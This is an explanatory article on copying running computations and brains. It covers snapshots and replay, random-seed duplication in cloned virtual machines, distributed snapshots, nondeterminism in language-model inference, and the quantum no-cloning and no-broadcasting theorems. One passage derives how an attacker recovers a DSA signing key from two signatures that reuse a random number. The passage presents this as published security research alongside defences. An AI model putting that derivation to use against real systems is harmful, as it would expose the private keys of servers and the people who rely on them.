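# Copying a Running Computation or a Brain When Quantum Effects or Chance Are Involved

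## What it means to copy a process that is still running

Copying a running process means making a second system that continues from the point the first has reached. This is routine with computers, but nobody can do it with a brain. A cloud company can pause a virtual machine (a simulated computer running as a program inside a real one), save its contents, and start any number of new machines from that record. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper by Amazon engineers, reports that starting a small virtual machine this way can take as little as 4 milliseconds.

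A copy of a process that depends on chance may diverge from the original even if both start in the same state. If the process depends on quantum states, it may be impossible to make a copy that starts in the same state, because no physical process can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem).

### Program, state and run

A program is a list of instructions in a file. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), a textbook chapter on operating systems, calls it "a lifeless thing" that sits on the disk until the operating system runs it. A process is the program in execution, and unlike the file, it has a state. The state consists of the contents of memory, the values in the processor's registers (small stores, one of which holds the place of the next instruction) and details such as which files are open. Operating systems routinely save and restore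 registers so that one process can wait while another uses the processor.

The list will be different for other kinds of process, so a general definition has to be broader. The state of a process is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it can do next. A run is one actual history of the process, including the particular outcomes of any chance events. One program can produce many different runs, and so can one state.

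A snapshot records the state of a running process so that the process can resume from it. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, a study of what goes wrong when people restart virtual machines, Ristenpart and Yilek insist that a full snapshot includes active memory. With a copy of the disk alone, the machine has to boot afresh and loses whatever it was in the middle of doing.

### Three standards of copying

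An *exact state copy* is a second system in the same full physical state as the original. A *statistical copy* is a second system whose possible futures have the same probabilities as the original's, to within a stated error. A *replay* is a second run that repeats the actual outcomes of the first. Programmers use replay to find intermittent bugs. *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems* (2003) describes replay as making a "facsimile of an execution" from an earlier recording.

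A copy can fully meet one of the three standards and still fail another. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin 20 times and records the results. Someone copies the program before the first toss, and both versions then run, each with its own coin. Each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences has the same probability in the copy as in the original, so the statistical copy has no error. Yet the chance that the two lists match on every toss is only about one in a million. On average they match on ten tosses, the same as two unrelated lists would.

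An exact state copy writes the same 20 results if the "coin" is an arithmetic rule that works from a number in the program's memory, because the copy has the same number. If each toss is instead a truly random physical event, even an exact state copy matches the original only about one time in a million, because nothing in the state at the moment of copying determined how the coins would fall. A copy made after the twelfth toss shares the first twelve results, and the other eight match one time in 256.

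A replay needs the results of the original's 20 coin tosses, which are 20 bits of data that do not exist until the tosses have been made. A replay is also not a statistical copy, because it always produces the recorded sequence, while the original could have produced any of about a million sequences. Nor can the recording supply a twenty-first toss. A statistical copy need not resemble the original internally. It can be a program in a different language on a different machine, as long as its coin is fair.

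A slightly biased coin shows what the "stated error" in the definition means in practice. If the copy's coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, an observer who sees one list of 20 tosses can guess which of the two programs produced it with about 52 percent accuracy at best, compared with 50 percent for blind guessing. Over ten thousand tosses, the same bias produces about 100 extra heads, which is twice the usual random scatter and starts to be noticeable. An error that is harmless over a short future may therefore matter over a long one, so a claim that something is a statistical copy should include a length of time.

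### Where unpredictability comes from

A process behaves nondeterministically when its recorded state and known inputs do not determine what it does next. This can happen for different reasons, and what a copy can achieve depends on which one applies.

The simplest case is pseudorandom numbers, which look random but which software computes from a stored starting value, the seed. Copying the program's state copies the seed too. *Random generator state cloning*, part of the documentation for the cryptographic library Mbed TLS, warns that two copies of a running application will produce the same "random" output until the generator gets a fresh seed. Ristenpart and Yilek observed this in the web browser Firefox. They took a snapshot of a virtual machine with Firefox open, then restored it repeatedly, sending the browser to one of two servers each time. Firefox should have picked a new secret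 number for each encrypted connection, but in all three trials it gave both servers the same one.

The repetition stopped if the user moved the mouse enough after the restart, because Firefox mixes new material into its generator after every 100 mouse events. Mouse movements are an unrecorded outside influence, as are the arrival times of network messages and the order in which a computer gives turns to a program's threads, the parts that run side by side. *Distributed Order Recording Techniques for Efficient Record-and-Replay of Multi-threaded Programs* (2026) deals with programs whose numerical results change from run to run for such reasons. *Execution replay and debugging* (2000) describes most parallel programs as nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can lead them down different paths.

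How much counts as outside influence on a process depends on where one draws its boundary. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) presents a debugging tool built on that fact. The tool records everything that crosses a chosen boundary and every source of nondeterminism within it, then reruns the computation from the record. Processors are mostly deterministic, so the record consists mainly of the results the operating system returns to the program and the timing of interruptions. A wider boundary would make many of these outside influences part of the state.

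A classical chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state grow quickly. One example is a process that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. Two starting numbers that differ by one part in a billion give unrelated results after about 30 doublings. An exact copy of a chaotic system's state, sealed off from disturbance, would stay in step with the original forever, while a very slightly imperfect copy would soon diverge. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Aaronson therefore treats chaos on its own as a practical obstacle to predicting a system that is still deterministic. He adds that forecasters can give well-calibrated odds for the weather despite chaos, meaning roughly that it rains on 30 percent of the days for which they say 30 percent. An imperfect copy may therefore still serve as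 a statistical copy, relative to what a forecaster can know, long after it has stopped matching the original day by day.

### Quantum chance and the qubit

Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, begins with a coin that someone has tossed and covered by hand. The coin is already heads or tails, and "50 percent heads" describes what an onlooker knows. Lifting the hand changes what the onlooker knows but not the coin.

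A qubit is the smallest quantum system. It has two distinguishable states, 0 and 1, and can also be in a superposition of them, described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for each state. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of the size of its amplitude. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so a second measurement gives the same result and the original amplitudes are lost.

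Unlike the covered coin's probabilities, a qubit's amplitudes can be negative (or complex). The "plus" state has amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and the "minus" state has 1/√2 and −1/√2. Measuring either state gives 0 half the time. But the standard Hadamard operation replaces amplitudes *a* and *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. After this operation, the plus state always gives 0 and the minus state always gives 1.

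Physicists handle both such cases and ordinary uncertainty about a system's state with the density matrix, a square table of numbers that gives the probabilities of the outcomes of every measurement on the system. For a qubit, the table has two rows. Its diagonal entries are the chances of 0 and of 1, and the other two entries describe the superposition. If a coin toss decides which of two states someone prepares, the density matrix is the average of the two states' density matrices.

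| Preparation of the qubit | Density matrix (first row; second row) | Chance of 0, measured at once | Chance of 0 after the Hadamard operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus state | ½, ½; ½, ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Minus state | ½, −½; −½, ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 0 or 1, by coin toss | ½, 0; 0, ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Plus or minus, by coin toss | ½, 0; 0, ½ | ½ | ½ |

If copies were tested only by measuring them immediately, all four preparations would pass as copies of one another. The second test rules out the first two. No test can distinguish the last two, because their density matrices are equal. Watrous explains that two quantum states give the same statistics for every possible measurement if and only if their density matrices are equal. For a single qubit considered alone, a perfect statistical copy is therefore one with the same density matrix as the original.

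"By itself" matters because of entanglement, a quantum link between systems whose joint state we cannot describe by giving each system's state separately. Suppose two qubits have amplitude 1/√2 for "both 0", the same for "both 1", and zero for the two mixed results. Each gives 0 half the time, and they always agree. If each had a separate state, the amplitude for a joint result would be the product of the individual amplitudes. Since "first 0, second 1" has amplitude zero, either the first qubit could never give 0 or the second could never give 1, but each of those results occurs half the time. If we replace one of the pair with a fresh qubit that has the same density matrix, the new qubit's own odds are right, but it agrees with the remaining qubit only half the time. So a copy can have the same statistics as the original when measured alone, yet lack the original's correlations with other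 systems.

Entanglement also provides the evidence that measurement does not simply reveal quantum results that were already fixed. Aaronson describes a game in which two players, who cannot communicate, each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. Their answers must be equal unless both received a 1, in which case they must differ. Players with only classical information win at most 75 percent of the time, whatever they agree beforehand. With an entangled pair they can win about 85 percent of the time, and experiments since the 1980s have given increasingly strong evidence that entangled particles break classical limits of this kind. Particles with predetermined answers to every possible measurement could not break these limits unless they signalled faster than light or their answers were somehow correlated in advance with the experimenters' choices. Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic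 interpretation of quantum theory that accepts faster-than-light influence and places all the randomness at the beginning of time. It makes the same predictions as the standard theory, so it does not help anyone predict the next result more accurately.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

Anyone who knows a system's quantum state can calculate the probability of each measurement outcome. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which no definite probabilities can be given. Aaronson's example is whether humans will make contact with extraterrestrials within 500 years. By contrast, almost everyone would give the same odds that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now. He also describes a bug that appears only when a program receives the number 3456. If a random number generator supplies the input, the programmer can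 calculate how rarely the bug will occur. If a user types the input, there are no such odds, and 3456 may be the one number the user cares about.

Some thinkers deny that Knightian uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty, arguing that the bets a person accepts or refuses always reveal a probability. Aaronson replies that this assumes a rational person must be willing to take one side of any bet, and that even people who reason correctly from evidence may start from different probabilities. He concedes that no theory in physics requires Knightian uncertainty in the way that quantum mechanics requires chance, but he suggests a quantum state that nobody knows as a possible physical source. If such uncertainty exists in nature, the standard of statistical copying would be hard to apply, because there would be no definite probabilities for the copy to match.

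"Nondeterministic" has a narrower meaning in the theory of computation. A nondeterministic Turing machine is an idealised computer that can have several permitted next steps, with no probabilities assigned to them. It accepts an input if at least one sequence of permitted steps ends in acceptance. Computation theorists would call the coin-tossing program probabilistic instead.

### Why it matters for minds

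Aaronson lists uses people have imagined for a copy of a mind: a climber makes a backup before a dangerous ascent, a traveller goes to Mars as a radio signal from which a machine builds a new body, and an uploaded person continues as software. He also includes prediction, because he can find no operational difference between a perfect predictor of someone's actions and a second instance of that person. The predictor must give accurate probabilities for what the person will do, though it need not foresee each choice, and it must get the information for this without destroying the person. It therefore has, in effect, a statistical copy. Backups and duplicates also raise puzzles about who survives. Whether anyone could make such a copy of a human brain is a question for physics and neuroscience, and Aaronson considers it unsolved.

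## How computers are snapshotted when their behaviour is not fixed

Pausing a virtual machine stops everything inside it at once, so its snapshot shows a single moment. A process running on many computers is harder to capture because its parts keep exchanging messages and share no clock, so they cannot all record their states at the same instant.

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), compare recording the state of a computer network to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too wide for one picture, so several photographers each capture part of it at slightly different times while the birds keep flying. The combined picture may show one bird twice and miss another. Chandy and Lamport's procedure avoids the equivalent errors in a network.

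### Recording a process that has no shared clock

Suppose machines A and B pass a single token back and forth, using one channel for each direction. The token is always at A, at B or in transit, so a full record of the system has to include the channels as well as the machines. The state of a channel is the list of messages sent through it but not yet received.

A careless recording can duplicate or lose the token. If A records its state while it holds the token, then sends it, and someone records the channel from A to B while the token is in it, the combined record shows two tokens. If someone records the channel while it is empty, and A then sends the token before recording its own state, the combined record shows none. In both cases, the two records reflect different numbers of messages sent by A. In a usable snapshot, the records of A and the channel must reflect the same number of messages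 sent, and the records of the channel and B must reflect the same number received.

Chandy and Lamport achieve this with markers, special messages that have no effect on the computation itself. Any machine can start the snapshot by recording its own state. All machines then follow these rules:

- A machine that records its state immediately sends a marker down each outgoing channel, before any other message.
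- If a marker reaches a machine that has not yet recorded its state, the machine does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty.
- If a marker reaches a machine that has already recorded its state, the machine records the channel's contents as the messages that arrived on it after that recording and before the marker.

Here is how it works if B starts a snapshot while the token is on its way from A.

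| Event | Entry in the snapshot |
|---|---|
| A sends the token to B | None |
| B starts the snapshot and sends a marker to A | B has no token |
| The token reaches B | None yet, but B notes the arrival |
| B's marker reaches A, and A sends a marker to B | A has no token; the channel from B to A is empty |
| A's marker reaches B | The channel from A to B holds the token |

The snapshot contains exactly one token, in transit from A to B. If A had started the snapshot while holding the token, A would have recorded the token and sent its marker before sending the token. The marker would have reached B first, so B would have recorded itself and the channel as empty, and the snapshot would still have contained exactly one token.

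The procedure depends on channels that lose no messages and deliver them in the order they were sent. A marker then separates the messages sent before the sender recorded its state from those sent after. The machines keep working during the snapshot.

### A recorded state that may never have occurred

The parts of such a snapshot are consistent with each other, but the whole may not match any moment in the actual run. Suppose A and B can each send a message at any time. A records its state, sends its marker, and then sends message M. Next, B sends message N, which reaches A. A's delayed marker then reaches B, and B records that it has sent N. When B's marker reaches A, A records N as in transit. The snapshot shows that B has sent N and A has not yet sent M, but this was never the case during the run, because A sent M before B sent N.

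But neither message depended on the other, so B could have sent N first. The system would then have passed through the recorded state, and if A had sent M and received N after that, the system would have ended up in the same state as it actually did. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could always have gone from the state in which the snapshot began to the recorded state, and from there to the state in which the snapshot ended.

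The proof reorders the events of the actual run. An event is early if it happened before its own machine recorded its state, and late otherwise. Wherever a late event comes directly before an early one, the two must be on different machines. The early event cannot be the arrival of a message sent by the late event, because a marker would have arrived before that message, making its arrival late. So neither event affects the other, and they can be swapped. Repeated swaps put all the early events before all the late ones, and the recorded state is the state between the two groups. Each machine's own events keep their order, so the actual order can't be distinguished from the new one using any machine's history.

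The theorem concerns what could happen, so a copy restarted from the snapshot may behave differently from the original. In the example, the copy of A might never send M. Chandy and Lamport mainly wanted to detect conditions that last once they arise, such as a deadlock in which every machine is waiting for another. A possible state is enough for this, because if the recorded state contains a deadlock, the real system has one by the time the snapshot is complete.

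### What this means for a brain scan that takes time

A scan of a working brain would face the same difficulty. Suppose a scanner records a nerve cell just before it fires and a connected cell just after the impulse arrives. The record then contains an effect without its cause. If the scanner instead records the fibre between the cells before the sending cell fires, the sending cell after it fires, and the receiving cell before the impulse arrives, the impulse is missing from the record, like the lost token.

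Chandy and Lamport showed that a computation can be restarted from a snapshot whose parts were recorded at different times. The snapshot must include every signal in transit exactly once, and no effect without its cause. But their proof assumes conditions that a brain does not meet. Nerve cells do not record their own states on request, and a scanner cannot send a marker down a nerve fibre behind the impulses already there. Cells also influence one another through chemicals that spread between them, not only through separate channels.

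Timing is also a problem for a slow scan of an active brain, which might record a state the brain could not have been in. In Chandy and Lamport's model, a message may take any finite time to arrive, so unrelated events can happen in either order. In a brain, a difference of a few milliseconds between two impulses can decide whether a third cell fires, so a reordering that the model permits may be physically impossible.

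Stopping the brain before the scan would remove the difficulty, as pausing does for a virtual machine, because the scanner could then take as long as it needed. The stopped brain would still have to preserve everything that mattered about its activity at that moment. Whether it did would depend on how much detail a recording of the brain must capture.

### Snapshots that copy the seed

Even a consistent snapshot can cause trouble when someone uses it twice. It includes the seeds of the software's random number generators and any random numbers that programs have drawn in advance. That is why Firefox sent the same secret number to two servers in a 2010 experiment by Ristenpart and Yilek. Chrome on Linux did the same, but only if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot.

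Ristenpart and Yilek also tested Apache, a widely used web server, and the consequences were worse. For each of several configurations, they restarted a virtual machine five times from one snapshot while a script tried to connect to the server every tenth of a second. They then checked each of the ten pairs of restarts for repeated random numbers. With the virtual machine software VirtualBox, the server had signed messages with the same random number in all ten pairs. With VMware, another virtual machine program, this happened in zero to six pairs, depending on the configuration.

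Apache refreshes its random number generator before each connection, but by default adds only the time in seconds, the process ID and some contents of memory. All of these can be the same after two restarts from the same snapshot. Correcting the machine's clock after a restart did not reliably help, because the server often began answering before the correction.

An attacker who sees two signatures made with the same random number can calculate the server's secret key. In DSA, the signature scheme that Ristenpart and Yilek attacked, each signature satisfies the equation *sk* = *h* + *xr*, in arithmetic modulo a public prime. Here *x* is the permanent secret key and *k* is a random number that should be new each time. The attacker knows the other three quantities, so one signature gives one equation with two unknowns. A second signature with a fresh *k* adds an equation but also another unknown.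 If *k* repeats, *r* repeats too, and subtracting one equation from the other gives *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂), which the attacker can substitute into either equation to find *x*.

Programs could fetch new random numbers from the operating system just before they need them, but these may repeat too, because the operating system's generator is also part of the snapshot. Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues tested this in *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014). For each experiment they took ten snapshots of an idle Linux machine, restarted each one ten times, and read 512 bits at a time from the generator. If two of these outputs matched in all 512 bits, the generator must have been in the same state both times.

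The Linux generator collected randomness from unpredictable events, such as disk timing, but passed it to the part that produced most output only when it estimated that it had enough. If the estimate was low when the snapshot was taken, every snapshot gave repeated numbers for the full 30 seconds of the test. When another program constantly drew on the generator, the repeats lasted for all 120 seconds of a longer test. The FreeBSD operating system repeated numbers for up to 100 seconds. Two of the three Windows 7 generators produced identical sequences for the full 30 minutes that Everspaugh and colleagues observed them.

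They also had the restarted Linux machines create encryption keys. With a security feature that shuffles the layout of memory switched off, 23 of 30 snapshots produced the same private key on both restarts. With the feature on, one snapshot in 27 gave two keys that shared a prime factor, which is enough to break both. The shuffling usually fed slightly different memory contents into the key generator.

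A separate Linux generator, used only inside the operating system, never repeated its output in 10,000 restarts on the virtual machine system Xen. Each time it produces a number, it reads a counter that advances with every processor cycle, billions of times a second. Restarts never take the same number of cycles, so the clones produced different numbers from the start. All of these systems are now old, and operating systems have since gained ways to detect a restart.

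### Making the clones differ

To make cryptography less sensitive to repeated random numbers, Ristenpart and Yilek propose scrambling each number together with the message and keys before use. Two clones that draw the same number but sign different messages then get different values of *k*, so the attack on the signing key fails. Clones that do the same thing with the same inputs still produce the same result.

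Other remedies reseed the generators themselves. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposes that programs mark the memory that holds a generator's state, so that the operating system erases it when the virtual machine is suspended. When the machine resumes, the generator reads zeros and fetches a new seed. Another remedy is to notify the machine that it has been cloned or restored. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a random 128-bit identifier that the virtual machine can read. The identifier changes when someone clones the machine or restores it from a snapshot or backup. It stays the same through a pause, a reboot, or a live migration, which moves a running machine to different hardware.

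Linux now reseeds its central random number generator when the identifier changes, but Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, pointed out that other generators on the machine, and identifiers meant to be unique, remained identical after cloning. AWS's *#SnapSafety* (2024), a talk from Amazon's cloud division, calls the mechanism "slightly racy" because it depends on the restarted system handling a notification, and a program may draw a number before that happens. All machines launched from one image begin in an identical state, so Amazon's current instructions, AWS's *Working with snapshots*, tell developers to create identifiers and secrets only after launch and to use a modified version of the cryptographic library OpenSSL.

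None of this helps a program that is snapshotted between drawing a random number and using it, because every clone will use the same number. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* concludes that only an outside control can prevent this in general, such as holding back all requests until the clone has refreshed itself. Amazon's service can do this because it decides when each machine receives work.

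Hardware randomness is different because its source lies outside the snapshot. Intel processors have an instruction, RDRAND, that returns random numbers from a circuit on the chip. Two clones that use it get different numbers even if they started with identical memory. The circuit contains a deterministic generator, which physical noise reseeds. If the snapshot also included that generator's internal state, the clones would get the same numbers until the next reseeding. After that, their numbers would match only if someone could copy the later noise too.

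### Replaying a run

Replay needs the opposite of these repairs, because the second run must receive exactly the same random numbers as the original. The recording tool's log of outside influences makes this possible. *Deterministic Record-and-Replay*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions that replay can be used to study an intruder's actions after the event, as well as to find bugs.

Suppose a program reads the clock, requests some random bytes and waits for a network message. To replay the run, the tool starts the program from the same initial state, supplies the logged values in place of the real clock and network, and repeats each interruption at the point where it originally occurred. The log must include any random numbers that came from a hardware source, but if a software generator produced them, its seed is enough.

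The tool that O'Callahan and colleagues describe reproduces the program's memory and registers exactly, with a few exceptions. It reproduces very little of the operating system's state, because the operating system's responses to the program come from the log. A replayed program can therefore go through every step of sending an email without an email leaving the computer.

Programs whose threads share memory are harder to replay. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. The result is 7 if one finishes before the other begins, but 6 if both read the counter before either writes to it. A replay has to reproduce the order of these reads and writes, which may change millions of times a second. *Distributed Order Recording Techniques for Efficient Record-and-Replay of Multi-threaded Programs* notes that an existing tool can handle such programs by recording every access to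 shared memory, but that this makes them much slower and takes a lot of storage.

Restoring a snapshot alone loses whatever happened after it was taken, but replaying the log from that point recovers the later state. Fault-tolerant systems combine the two to restore a failed machine to a state consistent with what other machines have already received from it.

### Why a language model gives different answers

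A language model's output depends on an outside influence that users cannot see. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a score for every possible next token. The software usually picks the token at random, favouring high scores. With the "temperature" setting at zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same text, but on most public services it does not.

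Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them one by one, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 every time, and the total is 1000. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

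Thinking Machines found that the order of calculations varies mainly because of how servers group requests. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor divides up its sums. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the processor does many calculations in parallel and some happen to finish sooner than others. But when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

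*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor with two computing units adding *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If this is the only request, each unit adds two of the numbers and the processor combines the results, which gives (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four requests, each unit handles whole requests and adds the four numbers in sequence. The user's request is the same in both cases, but more people are using the server in the second.

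Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

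Small rounding differences matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one case in which a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, leaving a different token with the highest score. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the texts then diverge. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers when it handled each prompt alone with its answers to the same prompts on a busy server. The two typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched again for more than a few.

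Results can also vary for reasons other than batch size. Qi and colleagues traced a case in which the batch contained only one request. A standard software component used for one part of the calculation gave slightly different results when run again on the same input. Switching that component off made repeated runs identical. So Thinking Machines' finding that repeated calculations agree exactly does not hold for every component in use, although here too the engineers could find and remove the cause.

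### What it costs to get the same answer every time

Adding in a fixed order is slower, because the processor can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines' test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, processed 24 to 36 percent less text in a given time when it ran deterministically. The slowdown also affected users who did not need repeatable answers. With 11 requests in progress, the server normally produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

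LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, generates text by the fast method and checks it afterwards. For requests that need determinism, it regularly recalculates a fixed number of recent tokens, always in the same arrangement so that the additions follow the same order. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the corrected version. It also replaces the fast method's stored intermediate results with those from the check, because tiny differences in them could change later tokens. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, within 3 percent of normal. Even when every request needed determinism, it had to recalculate at most about 11 percent of the tokens.

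Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the arrangement fixed from the start. It reads each prompt separately, then always generates text in a batch of 256 places, filling unused places with dummy entries. For one batch of 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with fixed-order calculations and 32.6 with CoRun. Across a range of models and tasks, CoRun processed 15 to 324 percent more text than the fixed-order method. It performs poorly when few people are using the server, because most of the 256 places are then empty.

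CoRun also covers temperatures above zero, where the software picks tokens at random. It attaches the random number generator's state to each request, rather than to a position in the batch, so that a request draws the same random numbers even if it changes position. A snapshot of a conversation with a language model therefore has to include this state for the copy to continue with the same words.

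BlockLock, a system by Qi and colleagues, lets requests share a batch but gives each protected request the same amount of space every time, however long the others are. In their tests, responses took less than 1 percent longer than with an ordinary setup of PyTorch, a common library for running such models. With ordinary batching, repeated answers to the same prompt matched only about 53 percent of the time when the other requests changed. BlockLock guarantees matching answers only between runs with the same batch size.

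These figures come from different models and machines, so they allow only a rough ranking of the methods. Results can also still vary in modes labelled "deterministic". In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) set the standard that the same model, set-up, prompt and generator state must give scores identical to the last bit, however the server schedules its work. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, a similar program. Most configurations passed every test with Llama 3.1-8B, but all of them failed some tests with Gemma 3-4B. Qin and colleagues then wrote their own system, with a computer-checked proof that it meets the standard under stated assumptions about the underlying software. It passed all 5,488 comparisons but ran more slowly than the normal modes of both programs.

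These guarantees hold only while the hardware and software stay the same, because a different chip may add in a different order. Image generators have the same problem even when the user fixes the seed, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no tested repair for them. Still, the causes are known, and every number involved is in ordinary memory, where an engineer can read and copy it without disturbing it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition of large models a "tractable engineering problem", and the results so far support that. A language model's answers vary at temperature zero because of choices made for speed, and engineers can reverse those choices at some loss of speed.

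## What quantum theory forbids and permits in copying

An engineer cannot read an unknown qubit like ordinary computer memory, because measuring it destroys the amplitudes. Duplicating the qubit without measuring it is also impossible, because the no-cloning theorem shows that no physical process can start with one system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state and end with two systems that each have that state.

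Wootters and Zurek published the no-cloning theorem in 1982, and Dieks published it independently the same year. James Park had published an equivalent result in 1970. *Copying Quantum States* (Maassen and Kümmerer, 2026) recounts that Dieks was responding to Nick Herbert, who had proposed using a quantum copier to send signals faster than light.

### Why no machine can clone an unknown state

The proof uses the overlap of two states, a number that measures how alike they are. For two qubit states with real amplitudes, the overlap is the product of their amplitudes for 0 plus the product of their amplitudes for 1. It is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty, such as the states 0 and 1. The state 0 and the plus state have an overlap of 1/√2, about 0.71, and no measurement can always tell them apart.

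When several systems are put side by side, their overlaps multiply. A quantum process preserves the overlap between two possible starting states, as long as the description includes everything involved.

Suppose a copier works for two states whose overlap is *x*. The blank qubit that will become the copy starts in the same state either way, so the initial overlap is *x* × 1 = *x*. At the end, both qubits are in one state or both are in the other, so the overlap is *x* × *x* = *x*². The process cannot change the overlap, so *x* = *x*², which is true only when *x* is 0 or 1. Wootters and Zurek (2025) state in *The no-cloning theorem* that perfect copying works only for orthogonal states, meaning states whose overlap is 0. To copy both the state 0 and the plus state, the process would have to reduce their overlap from 0.71 to 0.5.

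Maassen and Kümmerer complain that many textbooks stop there, although a real copier would have other parts, whose final states could depend on what it copied. Including these parts does not change the result. If the final states of the machine have overlap *m*, the equation becomes *x* = *x*²*m*. Unless *x* is 0, *xm* = 1, and since neither number can exceed 1, both must equal 1. The same argument covers a machine that measures, tosses coins or throws parts away, because its records and discarded parts count as parts of the machine.

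It is easy to build a copier that turns 0 into two 0s and 1 into two 1s, but it fails to copy superpositions. Quantum processes act on each part of a superposition separately, so if someone feeds this copier the plus state, the output is an entangled pair with amplitude 1/√2 for "both 0" and 1/√2 for "both 1". Measuring these two qubits always gives matching results, whereas two separate qubits in the plus state would have amplitude ½ for each of the four joint results and would give different results half the time. The copier also changes the state of the original qubit. A Hadamard operation turns a true plus state into a certain 0, but after the same operation, either qubit of the entangled pair gives 0 only half the time.

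The theorem also blocks Herbert's signalling scheme. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one qubit of an entangled pair. If Alice measures hers directly, Bob's qubit ends up as 0 or 1. If she applies the Hadamard operation first, his ends up as plus or minus. Bob cannot tell which she did, because an even random mixture of 0 and 1 has the same density matrix as an even random mixture of plus and minus. He could tell if he had a thousand clones of his qubit. If he measured them all directly, he would get the same result from every clone if Alice had measured directly, and a roughly even split if she had not. Alice could then send him a bit instantly over any distance. Wootters and Zurek point out that a copier built only for 0 and 1 would be useless for this, because it would turn a plus or minus state into a thousand entangled qubits that all give the same result when measured directly.

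### Copies that need only the right statistics

Cloning in this strict sense requires two independent systems. Broadcasting requires only that each output, examined alone, has the same density matrix as the original, which makes it a perfect statistical copy. The two outputs may be correlated in any way. In *Noncommuting mixed states cannot be broadcast* (1996), Barnum, Caves and colleagues worked out when broadcasting is possible.

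Maassen and Kümmerer use a photocopier to explain the difference between broadcasting and cloning a probability distribution. Suppose someone feeds in document A with probability 1/3 and document B with probability 2/3. A good photocopier produces two As with probability 1/3 and two Bs with probability 2/3. This broadcasts the distribution, since each sheet has the right odds, but doesn't clone it, since the sheets always match. Cloning would make the sheets independent, so they would differ four times in nine, which would be a fault in a photocopier.

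Barnum and colleagues proved that one device can broadcast two density matrices if and only if the matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them gives the same result in either order. The matrices for "0 with probability 1/3" and "0 with probability 1/2" have zeros off the diagonal, and such matrices always commute. The matrices for the state 0 and the plus state do not:

| Order of multiplication | Result (first row; second row) |
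|---|---|
| State 0 first, then plus | ½, ½; 0, 0 |
| Plus first, then state 0 | ½, 0; ½, 0 |

In physical terms, a family of states commutes if there is one measurement for which every state in the family is fully described by the odds of each result. A copier can then make that measurement and produce two systems that match the result. This works whatever the odds are because, as Maassen and Kümmerer put it, "The probability distribution takes care of itself." They also prove the harder converse, that any device that broadcasts a set of states must in effect measure and then prepare duplicates.

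Kalev and Hen (2007), in *The No-Broadcasting Theorem and its Classical Counterpart*, prove that states that do not commute cannot be broadcast. Their proof uses relative entropy, a measure of how well two states can be distinguished. Relative entropy stays constant in a quantum process when every system involved is included. Ignoring part of a system never raises it, and leaves it unchanged only if the ignored part adds no information. Suppose a device could broadcast either of two such states. Each output alone would distinguish the states as well as the original did. But an observer could make a different measurement on the second output, so the two outputs together would distinguish the states better than the original could, and no quantum process can do that.

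This also rules out making a second qubit that only has to give the same odds as an unknown qubit under every measurement, unless the original is disturbed.

Copying is easier when the copyist knows which measurement is coming. Suppose a process contains a qubit in the plus state and always measures it directly in the next step. The copyist can measure the qubit early and give the result to both versions of the process. Each version then gets a 0 half the time, as it should, although the two always get the same result. If the process would instead apply a Hadamard operation before measuring, the early measurement would change the odds of the result. So whether a process contains something impossible to copy depends on what it does next with its qubits, as well as on their state.

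### Known states and distinguishable states

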